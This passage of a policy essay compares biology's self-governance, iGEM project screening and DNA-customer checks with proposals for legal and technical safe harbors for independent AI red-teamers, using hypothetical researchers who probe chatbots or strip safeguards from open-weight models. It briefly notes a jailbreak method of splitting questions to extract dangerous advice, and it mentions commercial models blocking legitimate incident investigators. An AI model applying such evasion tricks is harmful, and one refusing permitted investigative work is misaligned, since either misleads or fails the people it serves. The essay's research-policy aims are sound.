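Mehlman and colleagues attribute the closure to the cost of liability insurance. The notice gives no reason, but it invites foundations interested in supporting a biosafety program to get in touch, which is consistent with a shortage of money. If the insurance explanation is right, the service failed because volunteers who give safety advice to strangers can be sued and no institution covered that risk, not because amateurs refused to ask or experts refused to answer.

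DIYbio.org itself also declined. Mehlman and colleagues write that it "essentially ceased operations in 2018". But according to the organization's own account, *About DIYbio.org*, it launched DIYbiosphere that year, an open directory of groups and projects that is now its main program, and substantially overhauled its site in 2026. It has therefore revived as a source of information but not as a governing body, since the advice service is still closed and the codes have not changed since 2011.

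### A biosafety board during the pandemic

The most detailed evidence about a review board comes from Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform where volunteers around the world worked on COVID-19 projects in 2020. For *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 1,300 pages of material, mostly public messages from March to August that year. They then interviewed 31 people: 13 who had worked on or discussed biosafety, 12 who had run or joined projects, and 6 platform leaders.

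Anyone could join JOGL and propose a project, and some early proposals worried people, including one to collect swabs, which would have brought the virus into volunteers' labs. On March 11 the chief executive proposed a biosafety board, and by early April its ten members had published 15 pages of guidelines. The guidelines covered assessing biological risk and collecting samples, and prohibited tests on people or animals without prior approval. The board could work fast because most members already knew each other, had a draft of the community handbook to borrow from and could consult a former president of the main biosafety association. Foundations and government agencies had paid for much of this groundwork, so an AI community starting from nothing should not expect to work as fast.

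The members disagreed about whether the board should approve projects or only advise on them, and they settled on advice. Some thought volunteers would leave if the board gave orders, and others thought it had no legitimate authority over them. A compulsory system would also have needed procedures for approvals, violations and appeals, which nobody had time to run. Members also worried about their own liability, and about whether outside professionals would join if the board took formal responsibility.

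The board's one real test came late in 2020, when RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for making and self-administering a COVID-19 vaccine, asked about joining the platform. The board had been inactive for months and did no formal review. Two of its members and some of JOGL's leaders met RaDVaC on a video call, and afterward the group stopped taking part. One interviewee said JOGL "shut down" RaDVaC, while another said JOGL had declined to work with the group but hadn't expelled it. Two interviewees thought the written guidelines had made it easier to say no. RaDVaC continued its work elsewhere, so JOGL upheld its own standards but may not have reduced anyone's risk.

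It is hard to tell whether the guidelines made any experiment safer. Nine of the 12 project participants knew about them, but none mentioned using them. Many projects never reached a stage where biosafety mattered, and most of the people who ran the advanced ones already had laboratory experience. The clearest finding is that all eight participants who had received grants from JOGL knew about the guidelines, compared with one of the other four. The grants were for a few thousand dollars, and applicants had to tick a box to confirm that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. With only 12 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers learn the rules when they have to accept them to get something they need.

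### A review board, a duty to report and the ham radio model

Mehlman and colleagues want to replace the closed advice service with a community review board. It would be a voluntary version, for researchers without a university, of the institutional review boards that must approve universities' experiments on people. Experimenters would submit their plans, confidentially if they wished, and volunteer experts would suggest changes. Community labs could nominate the experts, perhaps by a vote of their members, and the board could require a professional biosafety credential. Grants or crowdfunding would pay for administration. The board could attract submissions by arranging group insurance, and courts could encourage them by treating a favorable review as a sign that the experimenter had acted reasonably.

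They prefer this to a looser system in which people post plans on a blog and anyone can comment. The quality of that advice would depend on who replied, and people who wanted to keep a project private would stay away. Some people in the movement worry instead that formal ethics bodies may reproduce the features of university ethics that community biologists set out to escape, as Murray and Santos (2022) warn in *Community Bioethics*.

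A voluntary board learns nothing about people who avoid it, so Mehlman and colleagues also propose an ethical duty to report. Labs would write this duty into their codes and membership agreements, and anyone who learned of a seriously unsafe experiment would be expected to tell others or, in the worst cases, the FBI. The law rarely punishes people who merely know about a harmful experiment and keep quiet, so reporting now depends on individual conscience. Mehlman and colleagues don't discuss the risk that people may talk less about their work if any listener could be obliged to report it, which would reduce the openness that makes self-governance attractive.

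Amateur radio offers a stronger model. DIYbio.org's *Safety* page lists it among the hobbies whose codes and norms biologists could learn from. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission oversees the licensing of operators, but licensed amateurs volunteer to administer the written test, and other volunteers prepare the questions. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that a consortium of community labs could license buyers of biological reagents in a similar way.

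This arrangement is only partly self-governance, because people who know the hobby judge competence but the law gives their judgment force. Mehlman and colleagues observe that no comparable amateur activity, including rocketry, drones and computer hacking, relies entirely on self-regulation. Unlicensed radio operators also have to transmit a signal that other people can hear, whereas Owen's computer gives off no such signal when he fine-tunes a model in his spare room.

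### Codes and review in AI

AI researchers already have some norms, mostly borrowed from computing. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, is intended for everyone who works in computing. Under the code, they should access computer systems only with authorization or when the public good compels it. Marta could plausibly rely on the second condition. But the society can expel only its own members, and its code doesn't bind the developer that closes her account.

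Security researchers have a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes. Marta could follow each of these steps. The custom works less well for Owen because it depends on a company being able to fix the flaw for everyone, which is not possible with open weights.

Large machine-learning conferences provide some review. At NeurIPS, for example, reviewers can refer a submitted paper to separate ethics reviewers. By then, however, the authors have finished the experiment and may have posted the results online. Kuiken raised the same problem with the bird flu research.

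None of these would give Owen advice on his plan before he starts. It is unclear whether anyone offers such advice to AI researchers without an institution. In one respect, this service should be easier to run than the biologists' was. Volunteers answering a question about a home laboratory had to guess at the ventilation and the state of the equipment. Someone reviewing an AI project could read the exact prompts, training data and code, and could rerun a small experiment to check it.

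A community code for AI would be harder to write in another respect, because it would need its own list of rules for experiments. BioCurious can set its main limit in a few words because biologists had already sorted organisms into biosafety levels. Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, but those determine how the company protects its own models, so a hobbyist can't use them to tell which fine-tuning experiments are low-risk. The list might let members test hosted models with invented scenarios, require a second opinion before anyone removes a model's safeguards, and forbid training on material about weapons. A duty to report rogue experiments would need the same list, because people openly share models that refuse few requests and members would otherwise disagree about what counts as rogue.

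### People who don't join

The main objection to self-governance is that a code binds only those who accept it. Kuiken concedes in his Scientific American essay that community norms will have little effect on rogue individuals who intend harm, though he adds that such people could just as easily work in a government or university lab. Mehlman and colleagues also concede that disapproval and exclusion may not deter people who intend harm. *Envisioning grassroots science*, a study of DIY biology in Canada, Britain and Germany, calls the lack of institutional oversight one of the movement's central problems.

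The objection is more serious for AI than for biology. A biologist who leaves a community lab loses its equipment, but Owen already has everything he needs and can't be shut out. JOGL's experience suggests a partial substitute, which is to attach rules to what independent researchers still need from others, such as small grants, donated computing time, a place on a shared server or an introduction to someone at a developer. A funder could require a reviewed plan before paying for anything. This would reach many people who want to do serious work, but not those who can pay for it themselves.

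Supporters of self-governance can answer that regulators would have trouble finding Owen too, since the public learns of his experiments only if he publishes. A ban might therefore stop him from publishing his paper without preventing the fine-tuning. This is a good argument about Owen, but it doesn't address someone who wants to use a model without safeguards, who has no reason to consult a review board.

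The Saturday group best fits the case for self-governance. Its approval rule, its log and its ban on removing altered weights are close to what BioCurious requires. But the two members who approve an experiment are the proposer's friends. The group could follow the biosafety handbook by recruiting an outside adviser and writing down how it would expel a member. It should also expect the adviser to ask who would pay if something went wrong.

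A review board would be useful to Marta mainly for its expertise. A reviewer who understands machine learning could tell her how many times to repeat each prompt and whether her results might be due to chance. A record that she submitted her plan in advance would also help show good faith. The developer could still ignore that record and ban her, since she and her reviewers can make rules only for themselves.

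Owen would benefit most from advice when deciding what to release. A reviewer could ask whether other researchers need the altered weights to check his findings, or whether the paper and a description of the data would be enough. Nobody can recall a published model, so Owen would have to ask the board for advice, and the board would have to persuade him, before he uploaded it.

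## The case for a legal and technical safe harbor

Researchers' own codes can't stop a developer from suing them or closing their accounts, so supporters of a safe harbor want developers to make promises too. Many software companies already publicly promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them privately. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors, including the artist Reid Southen, asked AI developers for a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue researchers who meet stated conditions, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to close those researchers' accounts.

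### What each side would promise

The draft legal promise covers the main claims a developer could bring against someone who probes its hosted model. The developer would bring no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks, and would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

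The technical promise is weaker because the company would only make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would also agree not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Researchers could appeal a suspension, and the company would reinstate anyone it had penalized for good-faith work.

Both promises would cover any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, a much broader category than security alone. Longpre and colleagues start from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, under which testers must avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve safety. They extend it to every kind of unwanted model behavior. Marta's tests of drug advice would therefore qualify, even though she hasn't broken into any system.

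In return, researchers would test only the systems the company listed and would not disrupt the service for other users. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across someone else's data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. Marta could meet most of these conditions without changing her methods, since she uses her own account and invented patients. The waiting period might trouble her, because distressed people would keep using the chatbot in the meantime.

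### Who would judge good faith

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise offers little protection to someone whose findings embarrass the company. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is therefore that the company not be the only judge of good faith. If a dispute reached court, the researcher would have to show that she had followed the rules.

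A court would take far too long to settle a dispute over a closed account, so *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* suggests two other arrangements. One is for developers to let universities, government bodies and nonprofits approve researchers. Each organization would get API keys that the developer could trace to it, and would be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The other is to let researchers appeal suspensions, ideally to an independent reviewer.

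An appendix to the proposal combines the two. Researchers would register before they started, giving their names, API keys, institutions, sensitive topics and timetable. When the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the forbidden prompts matched the plan, whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules, and whether the account belonged to a recognized research institution. Appeals would follow published criteria and a fixed timetable, such as 30 days, and the company could ask the head of the researcher's department to vouch for the work.

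This version would exclude most unaffiliated researchers. Marta has no department, and her hospital is unlikely to vouch for work she does at home in the evenings. The legal promise depends on how a person behaves, but this version of the technical promise also depends on where they work. Longpre and colleagues don't discuss this difference, although they criticize companies' own access programs for favoring the well connected.

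The requirement could be looser than it sounds, because the examples given of acceptable institutions include EleutherAI and Masakhane, two research groups that grew out of online volunteer communities. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io similarly asks that developers offering extra help to "vetted" researchers define the term in writing, so that someone without an institution can qualify.

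### Seven companies' policies

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. The table gives their findings on safe harbors and appeals.

| Company | Protection for outside testers, early 2024 | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from late January, academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with the company as sole judge | None found |
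| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, with the company as sole judge | None found |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests if the tester reports the results, but no explicit legal promise | None found |
| Google | No safe harbor recorded | None found |
| Inflection | No safe harbor recorded | Yes |
| Midjourney | No safe harbor recorded | Yes |

The entry for Google is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Longpre and colleagues list it among the companies with safe harbors for security research. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they blocked a prompt. OpenAI added its protection for academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, so the campaign had some effect before it was public. The scope of that protection stayed unclear, and the researchers got no reply when they wrote to OpenAI about research exemptions from its usage policy.

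The comparison covers models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it is a poor guide to what these companies allow now. In June 2026 OpenAI still invited hackers acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and referred them to the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays for such reports. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good faith as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability. Testers may do only the minimum needed to prove that the flaw exists, and must not tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

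These rules fit Marta's work badly, though they are reasonable for someone who finds a way into a company's servers. One dangerous answer about a drug dose could be a fluke, so she would need to repeat a forbidden prompt many times to learn how often the model gives it. A rule that allows only the minimum needed to prove a flaw exists might not cover those repetitions.

### The evidence on suspensions and deterrence

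Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They describe the case of their co-author Southen, whom Midjourney banned repeatedly. They withhold the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had done, or whether the companies had other reasons to act.

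Their evidence that the rules deter research comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some people reportedly chose milder tests, such as text prompts instead of images or tools. Others shared their findings only with close contacts, or waited to see what happened to whoever went first. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker also mentioned a fear of losing the chance to work at the companies.

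Longpre and colleagues admit that this sample is skewed, because it includes only people who went ahead with safety research. It leaves out anyone the rules scared off entirely, so the problem could be worse than it looks. On the other hand, people who write a paper about obstacles to research have probably met more of them than most researchers. The paper also reports that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

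There is no well-documented case of someone abandoning an AI safety project for fear of a developer. The nearest example is the team that left Baidu's chatbot out of its main study, partly because of suspensions. The evidence from social media research is stronger. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica article on more than 100 researchers who said they had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit. But X was suing a research group at the time, whereas no AI developer is known to have sued a good-faith tester.

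The evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how often or how much research is lost as a result. That may be enough to justify the legal promise, since a company that never meant to sue researchers gives up almost nothing by making it. The technical promise is a bigger burden because someone has to review accounts, and some reviewers will make mistakes. Developers could improve the evidence by publishing how many suspended users appeal because they were doing research, and how many of those appeals succeed.

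### From the open letter to HackerOne

Longpre and colleagues published an open letter alongside the paper, which over 350 researchers and advocates signed. Longpre and two co-authors then took the idea to Congress in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They pointed out that leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and they thought few had kept the promise. Several companies had told them that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

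The idea next appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an AI safety bill. The report supported a safe harbor for outside evaluators for three reasons. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They are more varied than a developer's staff, so they notice different problems, and they don't depend on the developer for money. The first two reasons apply to amateurs at least as well as to professors.

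In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, published standard safe harbor wording that its customers can adopt. An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized research. The wording covers tests of how an AI system behaves, including attempts to bypass its safeguards, but only on systems the organization owns or controls.

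HackerOne's guidelines improve on the 2024 policies of Meta and Anthropic in two ways. The organization may not decide alone that someone acted in bad faith; if the two sides disagree, they are to consult best practices and standards. It also may not retroactively withdraw protection from work that qualified. But the guidelines are mainly a legal safe harbor, because they provide no independent reviewer and no appeal against a closed account.

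HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default in new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their program page. Neither the announcement nor the guidelines name any adopter. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. Marta would have to look for the badge on a developer's page and then check that the program covered the chatbot she uses, because adopting the safe harbor doesn't add any system to a program's scope.

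That same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommended safe harbors for both independent researchers and professional auditors. They set four conditions:

- The tester works in good faith under published rules.
- The tester discloses flaws responsibly, does not take or misuse sensitive information, and breaks no other law.
- Protection covers both lawsuits and account suspensions.
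- Nobody gets blanket immunity, and a tester may have to prove afterward that they met the conditions.

Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about liability than the 2024 group. They worry that an auditor could approve a system that later harms someone, and that neither the auditor nor the developer would have to pay. The danger is greater with auditors, whose approval may lead customers to trust a product, than with Marta, who only reports that something is wrong. A safe harbor for people like her could therefore be simpler than one for auditing firms.

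The list of supporters is growing, but it is weak evidence of agreement outside the field, and it includes no major AI developer. The same people appear on it repeatedly. Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped write the 2024 proposal, was a lead writer of the California report and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others. HackerOne, another supporter, sells services that depend on outsiders being willing to test its customers' systems. These connections don't make the arguments wrong.

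### Legislation

None of the ten state measures that Disclose.io reviewed contains a safe harbor, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. California passed its law without one even though the state's own experts had already recommended it.

Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack comes closest to a safe harbor, but as Disclose.io points out, a safe harbor would go further by forbidding developers to treat authorized tests as misuse. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research from developers' duties, but has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers. This doesn't hurt Owen, because the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, but it is another sign that legislators think of researchers as people affiliated with institutions.

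Section 9 of the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create a safe harbor for research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend it to generative AI. They also asked Congress to widen a Defense Department bug bounty to include unsafe model behavior as well as security flaws. The bounty would pay people for their findings, but it wouldn't protect anyone who tested a commercial chatbot on their own initiative.

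Unlike a company's promise, a statute could bind every developer, including those least willing to volunteer, and protect researchers from prosecutors as well as from companies. It would have to define good faith in terms that a court could apply to an amateur, such as a pharmacist testing a chatbot. Portugal's exemption for security researchers shows that legislators can base the conditions for protection on a researcher's conduct.

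### Reporting a flaw

Every version of the safe harbor requires researchers to report what they find, which can be difficult. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents, and in the summer of 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited a particular flaw.

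The reporting forms differ greatly. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the U.S. government, has 53. Some forms accept only security vulnerabilities, and others accept only incidents that have already happened. Most identify the system by little more than the model's name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the person reporting the problem used the website, the API or another company's product.

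Developers also rarely pass reports on to their competitors, even though a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. If Marta finds that she can get dangerous advice by splitting up her questions, the same trick may work on several chatbots, and she would have to fill in a different form for each company.

Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AI Incident Database. Anonymity matters most when there is no safe harbor, because a good flaw report lists the forbidden prompts the researcher sent, and the company can use them to find the researcher's account. But a researcher who stays anonymous will struggle to claim protection later, since the company can't connect the account it is about to close with the person who reported the flaw. Developers that want detailed reports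 from named people should therefore offer the safe harbor first.

FLARE-AI is also the name of the open-source reporting form that came out of this work. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30. The researcher can download the finished report or have the system send it to chosen developers, security agencies and incident databases in a format their software can read. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default.

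Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The team then fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. They haven't yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also can't make a developer read a report or forgive its author. It would still help Marta, who knows about drugs but not which of a dozen forms an AI company expects her to use.

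### Impostors and withdrawn promises

The obvious objection is that people who want dangerous answers will claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that hostile governments will find the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor protects only those who follow strict rules. Their claim that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" is too strong. The same three helped lead the 2024 paper, which more carefully states that the balance between wider participation and misuse needs more empirical study.

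The risk of impostors is a weak objection to the legal promise. An impostor who never reports a flaw, or who uses the answers to hurt someone, has broken the conditions and can still be sued. Since lying gains them no protection, a company can safely offer the promise to anyone, including amateurs.

Accounts are different because an impostor wants continued access. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon could register a plausible project and keep trying jailbreaks until one worked, and they would still have the instructions if they were later found to have acted in bad faith. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* suggests that this risk remains even when someone has a genuine research job. The risk is the best reason for the institutional check in the 2024 proposal, even though the check excludes Marta.

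A technical safe harbor would leave the model's safeguards on. Even authorized users run into them. Disclose.io describes how commercial models blocked requests from Hugging Face staff investigating an intrusion in July 2026, so the staff turned to an open-weight model. An impostor with a protected account would still have to get past the same refusals as everyone else, and even without a safe harbor, a banned impostor can often open another account. Protecting accounts would therefore add some danger, but a limited amount that depends on the subject. A developer could suspend an account at once over prompts about biological weapons, but send Marta a warning and let her explain. That could give her some protection without an institution behind her.

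Another objection is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Twitter opened a special API to researchers in 2021 and later shut it down. HackerOne's rule against retroactive removal would protect work already done, but not the rest of an unfinished project. Companies change owners and lawyers, and one that welcomes criticism while its products are popular may stop welcoming it after a scandal.

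The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that supported the open letter, sees voluntary policies as a first step that lets organizations build the capacity to fix the problems researchers report. That is plausible, and OpenAI's change in 2024 shows that persuasion can work. But the companies that told Klyman and colleagues they would wait for a law probably meant it, so a voluntary system is likely to protect researchers best at the companies where they already faced the least risk.

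### Crimes that no company can excuse

A developer can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. If the developer has publicly authorized the research, though, a computer crime charge would be hard to prove, because the offense usually depends on access without permission.

A developer's permission does not legally protect researchers whose tests involve child sexual abuse material. In many places, creating or possessing such images is a crime whatever the reason, even if they are synthetic. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce them may commit a serious offense if it does, and may commit another by attaching the result to a flaw report. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this, although Google sends people to a separate form for illegal content. FLARE-AI stops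 the normal report if the user answers yes to its third question, and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments give clear guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors. Britain moved in this direction in November 2025, when its government proposed a change in the law to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can produce these images. The change would protect authorized organizations but not volunteers. That restriction is sensible for this material because the tests can create illegal images and specialist bodies already know how to handle them. The Saturday group should ban such tests in its house rules, however good its members' intentions.

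### Models on a researcher's own computer

Owen would gain very little from a safe harbor, since he has no account for a developer to close. HackerOne's wording applies to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, which probably excludes the copy of a model in Owen's spare room. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on models whose weights are not public. Longpre and colleagues noted that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because testing them didn't put an account at risk.

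A developer's promise could help Owen only with his license. In 2024 Meta reserved the right to revoke a researcher's license even for Llama 2, a downloadable model, if it decided that the person had acted in bad faith. A developer could promise that removing a model's safeguards for research and reporting the results would not be grounds for revoking a license. Owen would also need protection if he wanted to test whether his findings held for a hosted model, because he would have to fine-tune it through the developer's API.

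Neither promise would settle whether he should publish his altered models, and waiting 90 days doesn't help when nobody can repair the copies. A safe harbor could reasonably protect his paper without protecting the release of a model that refuses nothing.

The Saturday group could gain the most, at least for its work on hosted models. It already approves plans in advance and keeps a log, which is much of what the 2024 registration form requires. But it has no sponsoring organization that a developer would recognize. It could ask an established volunteer research group to sponsor it, and would then use that group's API keys. The sponsor would be responsible for any misuse, so it would probably want to read the log and be able to revoke members' access.

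## The case for screening: iGEM, DNA customers and vetted model access

Under a safe harbor, a developer usually judges a researcher's good faith after the testing. Advocates of screening would check the project or the person first, so that outsiders who passed could do work that would be unwise to open to anonymous strangers. iGEM, the genetic engineering competition, has worked this way for over a decade. In *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs*, McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues (2014) noted that student projects became riskier as they became more ambitious, and saw screening as a way to accept a wider range of them.

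iGEM mostly checks projects, which means asking what someone plans to do and with which materials and precautions. AI companies have so far mostly checked people and organizations, which means asking who they are and often whether an institution will vouch for them. This difference matters a lot to amateurs, who may have an excellent plan but no institution to vouch for them.

### How iGEM screens a project

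iGEM grew from 5 teams in 2004 to 340 in 2018, according to Kuiken (2020), in *Biology Without Borders*. The number fell to 249 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but Bao, in *iGEM Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*, gives 397 teams and more than 8,000 participants for 2023. Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026) puts the 2025 competition at more than 400 teams. Most members are undergraduates, and every team goes through the safety review.

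Each iGEM team names a principal investigator, usually a professor, who is responsible for the team. The team looks for risks to its members, other people and the environment, and tries to replace dangerous materials with safer ones. It describes all this on a safety form. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021) required a first version by June 25 and a final version, signed by the principal investigator, by October 1. iGEM encourages the students to fill in the form themselves, and they must update it whenever their plans change.

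iGEM's *White List* (2021) tells teams what they may use without asking. It covers organisms, activities and "parts", which are pieces of DNA with a known function. The approved organisms include baker's yeast, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* and certified human cell lines. To use an organism or part that isn't on the list, a team must send in a Check-In form and wait for permission. The form explains where the team will get the material, what it will do with it and how it will manage the risks. The rule applies to everything the students handle, even an organism from which they only extract some DNA. iGEM may add to the list during a season but doesn't remove anything until the season ends, so a team won't find halfway through the summer that its approved yeast now needs permission.

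Some work is off limits even with a Check-In. Teams may not use whole organisms from the two most dangerous groups of pathogens, or parts from the most dangerous group. They also may not work in high-containment laboratories, release anything they make, or put it into a person.

Certified biosafety professionals at a company that works with iGEM read the forms and look for hazards the team missed. They report to the Safety and Security Committee, whose volunteer members come from industry, universities and governments on four continents. The committee makes the final decision. It can disqualify a team immediately and readmit it once it has changed the project. iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2019) also require teams to follow the laws and institutional rules that apply to them. A second company regularly screens the parts in iGEM's shared registry, and iGEM puts a red flag on any that could be dangerous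 in certain combinations. Teams need permission to use those parts too.

iGEM (2018) told participants that the committee's approval of their forms only gave them permission to take part, and that the committee could not certify that a project was completely safe or legal.

### The gene drive that reviewers missed

iGEM's list has opposite defaults for materials and activities. A team needs permission for any organism that the list doesn't mention, but it may carry out any activity that the list doesn't mention. Someone who thinks of a new experiment with ordinary materials can therefore get through without a special review, and in 2016 a team did something very similar.

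Students at the University of Minnesota tried to build a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to more offspring than in normal inheritance and can therefore spread through a wild population. *iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) explains that iGEM's safety committee had discussed gene drives but thought it had several years to write a policy. The students' project came only 11 months after researchers published a key demonstration in yeast. The team also worked in yeast, which is harmless, and filled in its safety form, and the professional who reviewed the form raised no concern. The university's biosafety office had no reporting rule for gene drives, and nobody had told it about the project. iGEM found out when the students arrived to present their results.

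The gene drive didn't work, and leading researchers told the press that the project wasn't dangerous. The students had thought about safety and designed a second genetic change to reverse the first. iGEM still considers the episode a near miss. Committee members drafted a policy at the event and published it in February 2017. A team that wants to build a gene drive now needs special permission and must discuss its plans on a call with at least one experienced gene drive researcher and one current or former regulator.

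Three teams in 2017 and three in 2018 reported gene drive projects, but the committee decided that none of the six was one. It rewrote its definition to reduce the confusion, and no team reported a gene drive project under the new version in the years that Millett and colleagues cover. Although two of these researchers worked for iGEM, they admit that the extra paperwork may have put students off. With no projects to examine, it is hard to tell whether the policy prevented dangerous experiments or discouraged safe and useful ones.

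The episode also shows the value of checking for problems in several ways. iGEM now asks about gene drives on the form, has a reviewer read the team's general description, and checks the website where each team posts its methods and results. Millett and colleagues say that many teams don't know the rules or fail to follow them, so a system that relied only on applicants being honest and well informed would miss many problems.

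### Reviewers who disagree

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) tested how far expert reviewers agree. The researchers asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students to rate four real iGEM projects for the risk that someone could misuse the results. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project on a five-point scale, and for some projects their ratings covered four of the five points. The experts also disagreed about what iGEM should do, with options ranging from more training to stopping the project.

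Reviewers would probably disagree less about ordinary projects, because Greene and colleagues deliberately chose ones that raised some concern. The reviewers also worked alone, whereas real committees usually discuss a case before they decide. But routine projects hardly need an expert, and for a difficult one, an applicant's chances may depend on who reads the form. One of the four projects, from 2018, aimed to help a fungus evade the immune system of cockroaches. iGEM later called it a near miss as well, and wrote new rules the following year.

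The experts disagreed even more about what share of all synthetic biology research could be misused in this way, with answers ranging from 3% to 100%. AI safety has had less time to settle such questions, so a review board for AI research should expect at least as much disagreement.

### Community labs in the competition

iGEM first admitted community labs in 2014 and set extra conditions for them. Under iGEM's *Community Labs* (2014), a team needed two advisors, access to a biosafety level 1 laboratory and a legal entity that could sign contracts. One person could not enter alone. A lab that couldn't legally do genetic engineering on its own premises could do that part of the work at a licensed institution, under supervision, or build equipment instead. A year later, iGEM's *CommunityLabs* (2015) gave the reason for the extra conditions: these teams were "not operating within the framework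 offered by academic institutions".

iGEM's *Team Requirements* (2021) added an adequate safety training program and made the lab's director the principal investigator, a role that a professor fills on a college team. Anyone could be a team member, with or without a degree. The competition still had a community labs track in 2026, according to a project page by the track's chair, *iGEM Foundation, Community Labs Track*.

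This is a sensible compromise. iGEM needs to know who is responsible for a team, and an incorporated lab with a named director can establish that almost as well as a university can. The compromise disadvantages people who work alone, however careful they are.

Teams accepted into the competition receive a kit of DNA parts. The 2025 *Meeting report* on the competition notes that they also get access to DNA synthesis through partnerships with suppliers such as IDT and Twist Bioscience. These benefits give teams a strong reason to fill in the forms. People who order DNA without a team face a cruder check.

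### How DNA suppliers check their customers

A company that makes DNA to order can check the order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. It can also check the buyer by trying to establish who they are and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.

Two federal departments, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, asked suppliers to screen their customers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and some other companies responded by agreeing to ship only to "valid business locations", which rules out home addresses and post office boxes. Mehlman and colleagues report that experimenters get around this rule with invented company names.

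The rule excludes honest people who work at home and is easy for dishonest buyers to evade. It is also a poor measure of danger, because a business address doesn't show the buyer's training, laboratory or plans. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that the government could require suppliers to verify addresses and penalize those that don't. This would deal with the invented companies, but honest amateurs still couldn't buy.

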